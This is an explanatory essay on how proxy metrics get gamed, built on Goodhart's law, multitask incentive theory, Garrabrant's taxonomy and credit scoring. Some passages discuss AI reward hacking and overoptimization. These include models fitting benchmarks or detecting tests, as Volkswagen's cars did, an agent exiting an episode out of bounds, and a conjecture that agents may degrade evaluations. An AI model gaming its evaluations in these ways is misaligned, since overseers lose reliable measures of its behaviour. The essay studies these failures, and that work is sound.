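# How proxy metrics are gamed in pricing and performance rating, and how verification can detect it

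## What a proxy metric is and why it invites gaming

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Health insurers count diagnoses to estimate how sick a group of patients is, and schools use tests to estimate how much pupils have learned. Most proxies work reasonably well at first, since sicker people tend to have more diagnoses on file and pupils who know more tend to score higher. But once money or rank depends on the number, the people who produce it gain from a higher number whether or not patients are sicker or pupils know more. Goodhart's law is the usual name for this tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone uses it for control or reward.

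A school might pay a mathematics teacher a bonus for every point her class's average rises on the state test. The school wants the pupils to learn mathematics, which is the *target*. The average test score is the *proxy*, and the teacher, whose pay depends on it, is the *measured party*. She can raise the score by explaining fractions better, or by spending all of March drilling the half-dozen question formats that come up every year and teaching tricks for ruling out wrong answers without doing the sum. The drilling raises the score but leaves the pupils' mathematics about the same. This is *gaming*, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve the target, whether or not they break a rule.

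A score can be misleading even if nobody gamed it. A scanner may misread the answer sheets, or half the class may have flu on the day of the test. Unintentional errors like these can raise or lower a score and largely cancel out across many classes, whereas gaming only raises scores.

Gaming is harder to distinguish from real improvement, since the same lesson can produce both. Timed practice on old exam papers probably teaches some arithmetic along with test-taking tricks. A workable way to separate the two is to ask how much of the gain would remain if the pupils took a different test of the same material.

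Fraud is the form of gaming in which the measured party lies or breaks a rule. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed answers to the statewide basic-skills tests to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating. An investigator can point to the rule she broke. A teacher who drills question formats also games the metric, but she breaks no rule and could describe her lessons truthfully to the school board, so a search for rule-breaking will miss her.

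### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s, when Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, central banks began to use the quantity of money in the economy to guide policy. They could not control inflation directly, but hoped they could control the money stock. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had shown the most stable past relation to national income in cash terms. Goodhart had worked on that relation for Britain, and in 1970 it looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the relation broke down within a couple of years for broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, but held up for narrow money. He attributed much of the failure to a change of regime that made banks compete for deposits. They bid interest rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, and broad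 money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

Goodhart noticed a pattern across countries. In most developed economies these relations broke down between 1972 and 1974, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he turned this into what he calls a jocular footnote, which said that a pattern that has held in past figures tends to break down once a government relies on it to steer the economy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry of his reposted online, says that the line rested on limited observation and no deeper theory. This is thin support for a law, since the evidence came from a few years in a handful of countries, and an oil shock in that period would have disturbed the figures anyway.

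According to the same entry, authorities that have set a goal also want to report that they met it, so they may adjust their own conduct or look away when they notice the firms they regulate manipulating the outcome. Later users of the law mostly omit this point, which implies that the user of a metric is not always the victim of the gaming.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from evaluating social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, think he arguably came first. Campbell's law is roughly that the more weight a society puts on a quantitative indicator when it makes decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught disadvantaged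 children and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. As Campbell's law predicts, the scores lost their value as information and the children lost teaching time.

The wording that people usually quote is neither man's. It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose article *‘Improving ratings’* (2009), first printed in 1997, dealt with the spread of audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (In that sentence "target" means a number that someone has set as a goal, which is nearly the reverse of the sense defined above.)

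These statements differ. Goodhart described a failure of inference: a policymaker acts on an old correlation, people change their behaviour, and the correlation breaks down. This can happen without any intent to deceive; the British banks were trying to attract deposits. The Lucas critique in economics develops a related point, that changing how an authority controls people changes how they behave. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, interprets Campbell as describing participants who deliberately exploit the metric. Strathern's sentence covers both situations but doesn't explain the mechanism in either. It also leaves out degree, so a measure seems to go from good to bad in a single step. Manheim and Garrabrant complain that loose use has made the term "Goodhart's law" ambiguous, and they divide it into four variants with different causes.

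### A small model of effort and gaming

How much of a rise in the score is real? A model with two choices in it gives a first answer. Let *e* be the points that the measured party adds to the score through real effort, and *g* the points it adds through gaming:

score = e + g + noise

Each point earns a reward *b*. Real effort costs the measured party e²/2 and gaming costs kg²/2. The squares mean that each further point comes harder than the last, and *k* sets how costly gaming is compared with honest work: when k is below 1, gaming is the cheaper way to a point. The noise averages out to zero, so a measured party that cares only about its average pay can ignore it. It then picks e and g to make

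b(e + g) − e²/2 − kg²/2

as large as possible. One more point of real effort brings in b and costs e, so effort is worth adding until e = b. One more point of gaming also brings in b but costs kg, so gaming is worth adding until g = b/k.

If b = 10 and k = 0.5, the measured party chooses e = 10 and g = 20. The score rises by 30, of which 10 is real improvement. The party collects 300 in rewards. Its time and trouble amount to 150, of which 100 goes into gaming.

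The share of the rise that reflects real learning is k/(1 + k), here one third, and does not depend on the bonus b. Doubling the bonus therefore doubles both learning and gaming. This result depends on the assumption of squared costs, so it should not be relied on too heavily. If gaming also had an entry cost, such as the time needed to learn the tricks or the shame of using them, a small bonus would produce no gaming and a large one would produce a lot.

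Dividing every score by three would correct for gaming only if all measured parties had the same k and the school knew it. Suppose a second teacher finds gaming harder, with k = 2, because her subject has fewer stock questions. She chooses e = 10, as her colleague does, and g = 5. Her score rises by 15 and her colleague's by 30 for the same work, so a ranking by score orders the two teachers by how easily they can game the score.

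The model also gives a best size for the bonus. Suppose each real point is worth 10 to the school. The measured party's costs count as costs to the whole arrangement, because the bonus only moves money between the two sides and the base salary can make up for it. If gaming were impossible, the best bonus would be 10 and the surplus would be 100 − 50 = 50. With k = 0.5, the same bonus produces 100 of value at a cost of 150, a loss of 50. The best bonus falls to 10 × k/(1 + k), about 3.3, and the surplus to about 17. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same observation in a footnote, saying that when an agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the employer should set the incentive to balance that waste against the genuine work the incentive brings. Anything that makes gaming more costly, such as the expected penalty from a random audit, raises the best bonus.

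### Why a reward for one task draws effort from others

The model understates the harm of gaming because it gives effort and gaming separate costs, so a teacher who drills question formats still teaches fractions as well as before. In practice, instruction time is roughly fixed, so coaching for the test replaces teaching, as the economist Derek Neal argues in slides on education policy hosted by the World Bank.

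Holmstrom and Milgrom supplied the general theory. Economists had previously mostly studied workers with a single task, for whom the case for a bonus is strong and limited mainly by the risk that a noisy measure makes their pay unpredictable. But fixed wages are widespread, even where good measures of output exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work.

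In their teaching example a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test picks up, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. The best bonus per point for basic skills comes out as

b = (V₁ − V₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

V₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and V₂ is the same for thinking skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly extra effort on each task gets harder for the teacher, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes extra work on the other harder. The denominator reflects the older concern with risk, since the bonus shrinks as the noise in the test (σ²) and the teacher's dislike of risk (r) grow.

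The numerator is the new part of the formula. Suppose the test has no noise, both kinds of learning are worth 10, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6. The best bonus is then 10 − 6 = 4, well below the 10 that basic skills are worth. If thinking skills are worth 20, the best bonus is 10 − 12 = −2, and the school would in principle want to pay for lower scores. Since any teacher can produce a low score without effort, the best bonus in practice is zero. So a school may do best to pay no bonus for test scores even when the test perfectly measures something it values.

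These conclusions depend on the sign of C₁₂. If teaching the basics makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus goes up instead of down. Much of the disagreement over test-based pay is about C₁₂, which cannot be determined from theory.

In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a building contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. The contractor minds only how many hours he works in total, not how he divides them. Under a fixed fee, he is willing to work some hours anyway and will split them as she asks, so she gets a job that is worth something to her. If she adds a bonus for finishing on time, every hour he spends on care costs him bonus money, so he puts all his effort into speed. A penalty for finishing on time would be no better, because he would then neglect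 speed altogether. The best contract therefore has no incentive clause, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

The result depends on workers being willing to put in some hours for a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, and the argument fails for a worker who does nothing without a bonus. Care is also essential in the example; when the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, some bonus is usually worthwhile. In general, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the best reward for any task falls as the other tasks competing for the same attention become harder to measure.

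Some business practices are consistent with this. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, a franchisee kept at least 90% of each additional dollar of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The franchisee owns the long-run value of the business and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on commission would have a reason to run it down. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of independent agents. However, these examples show how firms arrange pay, and they don't include direct observations of effort moving from one task to another.

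*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is the variation in a measure that the worker can't control, which is the noise term in the model above. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the thing the employer values. People often try to improve a metric by reducing noise, with longer tests, larger samples and better scanners, but this doesn't reduce distortion. A very precise measure of the wrong thing can be worse than a rough one if its precision leads the employer to attach larger rewards or penalties to it.

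Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, besides adjusting pay, an employer can gain by grouping tasks into jobs according to how easily they can be measured, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. A school might assign the teaching of basic skills and higher-order thinking to different teachers. This protects the unmeasured task, but it doesn't stop the basic skills teacher from drilling students on question formats.

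### What makes gaming hard to see

The user of a metric sees only the sum of effort e, gaming g and noise. A rise of 30 points could come from 10 points of effort and 20 of gaming, or from 30 points of effort and no gaming. Two conditions keep the user from telling these cases apart.

One is a *proxy gap*, a difference between what a check accepts and what it is meant to establish. The state test accepts right answers to familiar questions, but it is meant to establish that pupils can do mathematics. Gaming exploits this difference. The gap can be wide even where the proxy once tracked the target closely. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and therefore awards marks for asking them. The observation was correct, but the questions were probably more a sign of interest than a cause of learning, and the marks will prompt many questions that only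 hold up the class.

The other is *control of the evidence by the measured party*. Manheim wants designers to check, as one property of a metric, who can change the data. Often the measured party can, because it is present when the data are produced. For example, teachers supervise their own pupils' exams, and clinics write their own diagnosis codes. Whoever supplies the evidence can also choose what to leave out, and the user may have nothing else to compare it with.

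Volkswagen's diesel cars met both conditions. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recount how the company's engineers wrote software that detected when an emissions test was under way and changed the car's performance until the test ended. Passing the test did not establish that a car ran cleanly on the road, and the manufacturer's own code controlled the car while regulators measured it. Gasser and colleagues see the same risk in the testing of AI models, where developers could copy the trick deliberately but might not need to. Benchmark results feed back into training, so a model can come to fit the test without any engineer having studied how the test works.

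## The variants of Goodhart's law

Volkswagen's engineers set out to beat a test, but proxies also fail when nobody is trying to game them. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts proxy failures by mechanism into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each form a small formal model, in which G is the target, M is the proxy, and a "regulator" (whoever uses the metric) keeps only the cases whose M passes a cut-off. The type of failure matters in practice because the remedies conflict. The regulator should keep picking the highest score if the failure is regressional, but not if it is extremal.

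### Regressional: top scores are partly luck

Selecting on an imperfect proxy selects for the target and also for whatever else raises the proxy. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, and height itself helps, but the best player, by Garrabrant's account, is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Formally, M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G is the target, and X is noise unrelated to G. A very high M usually comes from both a high G and a high X, so G tends to be lower than M.

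To work out how far short, suppose that G and X are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. Let the best guess at the target be some fraction β of the score. The guess misses by G − βM. If that miss still moved up or down with M, a different fraction would do better, so the right β makes the covariance between the miss and the score zero:

Cov(G, M) − β·Var(M) = 0

Since the noise is unrelated to the target, Cov(G, M) is just Var(G), and Var(M) is Var(G) + Var(X). Therefore

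E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

The last step requires the variables to be jointly normal. Zero covariance then means independence, so the miss averages zero at every score and the same fraction holds however high the score goes. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a score of 3 implies an expected target of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is luck.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) covers the case where the average is not zero, in which the estimate of the true value shrinks towards the average. If the average test score is 70 and 60% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between pupils, the expected true level of a pupil who scores 90 is 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82.

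This form does little damage. The expected target still rises with the score, so the highest scorer is still the best choice, and Garrabrant advises picking it but discounting its score. A better proxy also helps. Averaging two equally noisy tests halves the noise variance, which raises the fraction from 1/2 to 2/3, so an average score of 3 implies an expected target of 2. Alternatively, the regulator can choose with one test and estimate the target with another whose errors are independent, as machine-learning developers do when they hold back data for a final check.

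The derivation implies that if regressional error were the only problem, the true value would always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues trained language models against reward models, which are learned scorers that stand in for a better judgement of each answer (the "gold" reward), and found that the gold reward did not keep rising with the proxy. They conclude that either the noise broke the derivation's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was at work. Normality is doubtful here in any case. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots gold scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and finds systematic departures from the normal curve, particularly in the tails, where hard selection operates.

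### Extremal: unusual scores come from unusual places

Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but that pattern comes from people of ordinary height and may not hold at extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and could not walk without leg braces.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways for a pattern to give out at the extremes. The regulator may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through a gentle curve, whose error was too small to notice until selection pushed cases far along it. Or the process itself may change past some point:

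G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

A wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit fits this description. Its readings predict damage accurately up to that limit but poorly above it.

Garrabrant gives a geometric example in which the proxy fails at its extreme even though the correlation never changes. The proxy and target follow a bell curve with a correlation of, say, 0.8, but only points within a distance of 5 from the origin can exist. At a proxy value of 3, the expected target is about 2.4. At 4.9, the target can be at most about 1, and at 5 it must be zero. Choosing the point with the highest proxy therefore works well with a few hundred draws, but with enough draws the chosen point has a proxy near 5 and a target near zero.

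Heavy-tailed error can produce a similar disappointment without any boundary. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with city sizes and insurance losses. Suppose again that the proxy is the target plus independent error, and that a good candidate has a target value of 1 and a poor one has a target value of 0. To clear a cut-off of 5, the good candidate needs an error above 4 and the poor one needs an error above 5. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to clear the cut-off.

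| Error distribution | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 110 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is x^−2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

When the error is normally distributed, raising the cut-off increasingly favours the good candidate. When it is exponential, raising the cut-off stops helping, and when it follows a power law, raising the cut-off shrinks the good candidate's advantage. At a cut-off of 50 that advantage is only 5%, because nearly everyone who passes does so through one enormous error, and an extra point of real quality hardly affects who has one. The selected group then resembles the pool it came from.

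El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove versions of these results. For a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 with power-law error, the expected target first rises as selection tightens, then falls back to one half, the same as for a random draw. By their rule of thumb for such error, a regulator should not select more narrowly than the top 14% even if proxy and target correlate at 0.99, and safe selection of the top 1% needs a correlation of 0.99995. With normal error and a correlation of 0.99, their approximation allows selection down to roughly one case in fifty billion. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sums up the results so far as suggesting that selection stays useful when the target has a heavier tail than the error, since an enormous score is then more likely to reflect a high target value.

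El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on that measure but only 986 on true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction score for any setting was 56,539. A toy model with chosen parameters can't provide compelling evidence about real systems, and they don't claim that it does.

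Developers often train a language model against a learned reward while penalising it for drifting from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reward's error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can increase real usefulness without limit. It also proved that with heavy-tailed error, some models get unlimited reward at a small penalty while being no more useful than the original. Whether real errors are heavy-tailed is an empirical question, and the reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed.

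Heavy-tailed independent error belongs partly to the regressional form and partly to the extremal form. Its cause is plain noise, which is regressional, but its consequence is extremal, and so is the remedy, which is to stop short of maximizing the proxy. Thomas and Kwa first worked out this case in a post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and they explain in the discussion of that post that they assumed independence because they meant to study the regressional form. Garrabrant recommends quantilization, which means choosing at random from, say, the best tenth of options, and regularization, which means penalizing options that are far from familiar ones. Kwa and colleagues show that one common penalty can fail when the tail is heavy.

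### Causal: pushing on a correlate

Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to be better at basketball, and starts practising. Practice improves the proxy, skill, but not the target, height, because height affects skill and not the other way round. In the notation of causal inference, the mistake is to confuse E[G | M = m], the expected target among cases that happen to have proxy m, with E[G | do(M = m)], the expected target when someone sets the proxy to m.

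Manheim's teacher, who awards marks for asking questions, makes this mistake, and it can be put in numbers. Suppose pupils' interest drives both their questions and their learning:

questions = interest + u, and learning = interest + v

where interest, u and v are independent and each has variance 1. In the records, a pupil who is one unit above average in questions is half a unit above average in learning. If the teacher rewards questions until everyone asks one unit more, she will expect half a unit of extra learning. She will get none, since interest hasn't moved.

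Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can intervene: the metric, an intermediary between the target and the metric, and a shared cause of both. Treating a fever illustrates the first two. The target is to get rid of the infection, which raises body temperature and therefore the thermometer reading. Holding the thermometer under cold water changes only the metric. Giving aspirin lowers body temperature, the intermediary, and the patient may feel better, but the reading no longer gives information about the infection. A successful policy that changes a shared cause can also make the proxy stop working. If the teacher above made everyone equally and intensely interested, learning would rise, but the correlation between questions and learning would drop from 0.5 to zero because only u and v would still vary.

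The causal form does not require ignorance either. In another of their examples, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

Garrabrant tests for this form by asking whether the problem would go away if the regulator picked cases that already had a high proxy value instead of producing them. Choosing between two finished algorithms by their results on sample inputs avoids this problem, because the choice does not affect how either performs. If the regulator has to intervene, the remedy is to establish first that the proxy causes the target, by experiment if possible. Garrabrant reports having trouble finding realistic examples, because people often avoid the crude versions, such as eating caviar to get rich. The causal structure is harder to see in larger systems. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On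 the strength of goodhart's law* that a learning system that ignores the causal structure behind its data can drift from its intended goal. They distinguish three structures that lead to this drift, the classic one being a hidden common cause.

### Adversarial: someone else has a stake in the number

In Garrabrant's adversarial variant, a regulator who selects on a proxy gives other people a reason to make high values of the proxy coincide with what they want. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant regards this variant as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The British banks of the early 1970s fit it only if "adversary" means anyone with different aims.

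Manheim and Garrabrant split the form by what the other party is responding to. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator offers a reward for the metric and the agent finds an easy way to produce it. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the bounty. In the formal model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was constant or invisible in the old data and increases it. Nobody bred cobras before the bounty, so the number of dead cobras was a fair sign of how many had been removed from the streets.

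In *adversarial misalignment* no one has offered the agent anything. The agent sees how the regulator selects and makes use of it. The model is

regulator's proxy = G_R + X, and agent's ranking = G_A × X

where G_R and G_A are what the regulator and the agent each want, and X is the regulator's error. Picture a fund that buys any loan with a credit score above 700, and a broker who earns a different commission on each loan. He alters no scores. He looks for loans on which the score happens to flatter the borrower (high X) and the commission is large (high G_A), and sends the fund those. If X averages zero, his ranking is uncorrelated with his commission over all loans. Among loans that pass the fund's cut-off X tends to be high, so there the ranking does track commission. The fund's own rule has done his sorting for him.

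Breeding cobras for a bounty leaves physical evidence, such as a cage of snakes. A loan broker can game a metric by selecting which loans to submit. Every document in the broker's file is genuine, so an inspector who checks each loan individually will find nothing wrong.

Adversaries can also exploit the other forms. Only a few cases have extreme scores, so an agent who wants to influence the outcome can concentrate on those. Garrabrant acknowledges that little is known about remedies. He thinks keeping the metric secret may work against ordinary opponents, but doubts that it would work against a much more intelligent one. Secrecy is also often unavailable. Lenders in regulated markets, for example, have to explain credit scores to customers, who can then use the explanation to raise their scores. For want of anything better, Garrabrant also suggests choosing a proxy so simple, and pursuing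 it so hard, that opponents have little room to tie their own goals to it.

### Two objections to the list

A later post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the "regressional" variant is not what Goodhart meant, because he wrote of regularities that collapse under pressure. If taller players are better on average, even among the tallest, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone used it and remains one afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The post would reserve the law for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings. The one exception it allows is that people may underestimate how much the best on one measure differ from the best on another, even when the two correlate strongly.

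The objection is right about history but less clearly right about the statistics, as the post partly concedes in a parenthesis about correlation within a restricted range. If a regulator keeps only scores above a high cut-off in the equal-variance case, most of them fall just above it and hardly differ, while luck varies as much as ever. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between score and target within the selected group shrinks towards zero, even though the group's average target value climbs. The regulator can therefore still use the score to select a good group, but it is nearly useless for ranking the group's members.

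The post also argues that "adversarial" covers too much, and it tentatively subdivides the category. An incentive may have the wrong optimum, or it may have the right optimum but push the agent in the wrong direction on the way there. In one of the post's cases, an AI agent learning to cross a room could end the episode by walking out of bounds. It did so because ending quickly with no reward was better than a long run that risked penalties. Executives who inflate earnings for a bonus are a different case, since they corrupt the information itself. The post also raises the concern that this form is likely to overlap with the others, because it is defined in terms of agents and they are defined statistically. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) is an example of such overlap. It derives how an agent's conduct changes with the rule that scores it, and classes the change as causal Goodhart,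 though others would call the agent an adversary.

Manheim replied in the comments that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial form as less clear than the others and in need of work. He added that every failure among several agents is ultimately one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure, while "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how it happened. This seems the best way to use the list, and it makes the complaint about breadth much weaker. He did not answer the historical objection directly, but pointed to the paper's treatment of strongly correlated measures and to later writing.

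### Sorting by the user's mistake instead

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which Mateusz wrote at Convergence Analysis, classifies cases differently, by what the person who intervened got wrong. A causal diagram has arrows between variables (structure), a formula for how each variable depends on the ones before it (function), and chance inputs (randomness). The person can be wrong about any of these for one of three reasons: the belief was false when they learned it, it went out of date, or their own action made it false.

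Garrabrant's forms mostly fit into this grid. The causal form is an error of structure and the extremal form an error of function. In the adversarial form, the world has changed between learning and acting. The regressional form fits less obviously. Mateusz describes it as a path from the action to the measurement that bypasses the target, which makes sense because choosing a candidate also means choosing that candidate's luck. Heavy tails, which fell between two of Garrabrant's forms, belong under randomness. One example there is a planner who assumes that severe accidents are rarer than they are.

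The grid's categories also overlap. Mateusz puts the old belief that light drinking is good for health under function, because the supposed curve was wrong. But it was wrong because many abstainers had a history of alcohol abuse, a hidden common cause that seems to belong under structure. A larger drawback for detecting gaming is that the grid has no category for adversaries. They appear once as a changed environment and once as noise that is not really random, but unlike a changed environment, an opponent will respond to the correction.

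### Strong, weak and benign forms

The dispute over the regressional form was about whether to measure the correlation or the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines both as the cut-off on the proxy rises without limit.

| Outcome | Correlation among the selected | Expected target among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | goes to its maximum |
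| Benign | goes to zero | goes to its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | goes to its minimum |

The meanings of "weak" and "strong" have changed since El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who called Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. In their example with a uniformly distributed target and power-law error, the expected target rises to a peak, then falls and settles at one half. The law is strong here in their sense because the expected target falls after its peak, but weak in the newer sense because it does not fall to zero.

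Earlier theorems mostly assumed that the error is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption in two cases. In the first, target and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and for a high cut-off m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0 this is the regressional fraction again. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a benign outcome. Without that condition, harder selection can lower the target. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the error is larger than the target and runs against it, and the fraction is −0.25. Nobody would adopt such a proxy from clean data, since it correlates negatively with the target. But a test score could become such a proxy after adoption if the weakest schools drilled for the test the most.

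In their second case, the target follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and constructed so that large errors occur with small targets. With a tail parameter of 3 and a minimum error of 1, the expected target among cases that pass a cut-off of 10 is about 0.01, a hundredth of the average. With a lighter tail, the expected target falls faster as the cut-off rises, because a huge error then comes with an even smaller target. This is a single constructed example and does not show that dependent heavy-tailed error always has this effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already given a more extreme example, in which selection drives the expected target to minus infinity although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target. Neither pair models an opponent, but gaming is an obvious way for error to come to depend on the target.

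### When is a proxy impossible to game?

Other researchers study whether any change could raise the proxy and lower the target, however unlikely that change is. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions, a proxy and a true reward, *hackable* if one way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

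In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, hacking is impossible, because the proxy never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. If the proxy rewards only the attic, hacking is possible, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

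That reassurance no longer holds once the robot can vary what it does from day to day. Under the earlier proxy that leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else scores 0.5, and its work is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days scores 0.4, so the proxy ranks it lower, even though its work is worth 1.4.

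Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The value of a behaviour is the sum, over all the agent's actions, of the reward for each action times how often the agent takes it. If these frequencies can vary freely by small amounts, some small change in them will raise the value under one set of rewards and lower it under another, unless one reward is constant, and so gives no guidance, or the two rank every behaviour identically. Only these exceptional pairs are unhackable. The same holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic behaviour is considered. If the agent chooses from a finite list of behaviours, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though a designer might not think of it.

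The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Its definition of "hackable" is also broad. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some unrewarded behaviour would solve climate change, even though no robot will find that behaviour while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Almost any real proxy that a school or an insurer uses leaves room for gaming, so proving that the room exists is of little use. It is more useful to find out how easily people can game the proxy and how much harm that does.

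*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory to AI agents to try to predict which dimensions of quality will suffer. It assumes that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that the agent's resources are limited. The agent weighs each dimension partly by the evaluation and partly by what the designer wants. If two dimensions matter equally to the designer, the evaluation covers only one, and the two influences count equally, the agent gives the unmeasured dimension half the weight of the measured one. If output on each dimension grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the unmeasured dimension then receives 20% of the effort instead of the 50% the designer would prefer.

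They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools bring at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools at least 210. The share of these dimensions that evaluation covers then tends to zero unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast as the square of the number of tools. This argument counts each interaction as a separate thing to check, but one good test of the finished work might make those separate checks unnecessary. Their suggestion that a capable enough agent will move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it is a conjecture.

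### Credit scores that borrowers can inflate

Gamba and Hennessy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* analyzes how adversarial pressure can affect a metric without ruining it. A lender has clean records from borrowers who never faced a scoring model. The chance of repayment depends on a + bx, where x might be a financial ratio. The lender then announces the model to new borrowers, who can inflate x at a cost, and uses it to set their interest rates.

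If the lender re-estimates the model on the new borrowers, the coefficients stay the same when b is zero, because x never predicted repayment. If b is positive, the intercept a, the slope b or both must fall. The slope can rise even though the input has become less reliable. Borrowers with a low x gain more from inflating it, because the interest rate is more sensitive to x at the bottom of the scale, so they inflate it more and the reported values move closer together. For example, suppose two borrowers with x = 0 and x = 1 repay with probability 0.50 and 0.75. If the first adds 0.3 and the second adds 0.1, the lender sees 0.3 and 1.1. The line relating repayment probability to reported x then has a slope of 0.31, up from 0.25, and an intercept of 0.41, down from 0.50.

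A lender who keeps re-estimating may reach a model that is correct for the borrowers who respond to it, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. When b is positive, such a model also has a lower intercept or slope than the clean one, but its slope is never zero, so the gamed input x keeps some predictive value. If the slope were zero, borrowers would have no reason to inflate x, the data would be clean, and x would predict repayment again.

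In one case the metric keeps all of its predictive power. Suppose that each borrower can either inflate x by a fixed 0.2 or leave it alone, and that everyone finds it worthwhile to inflate. With b = 0.25, the lender lowers the intercept by 0.05 and predicts exactly as well as before, so the borrowers' effort is wasted. Predictions get worse when some borrowers inflate x and others don't, much as unequal costs of gaming distorted the ranking of the two teachers in the effort-and-gaming model. A lender who can commit to a model in advance may even gain by exaggerating the slope so that everyone inflates. In the paper's calculations, this advantage nearly vanishes when borrowers choose how much to inflate and face quadratic costs.

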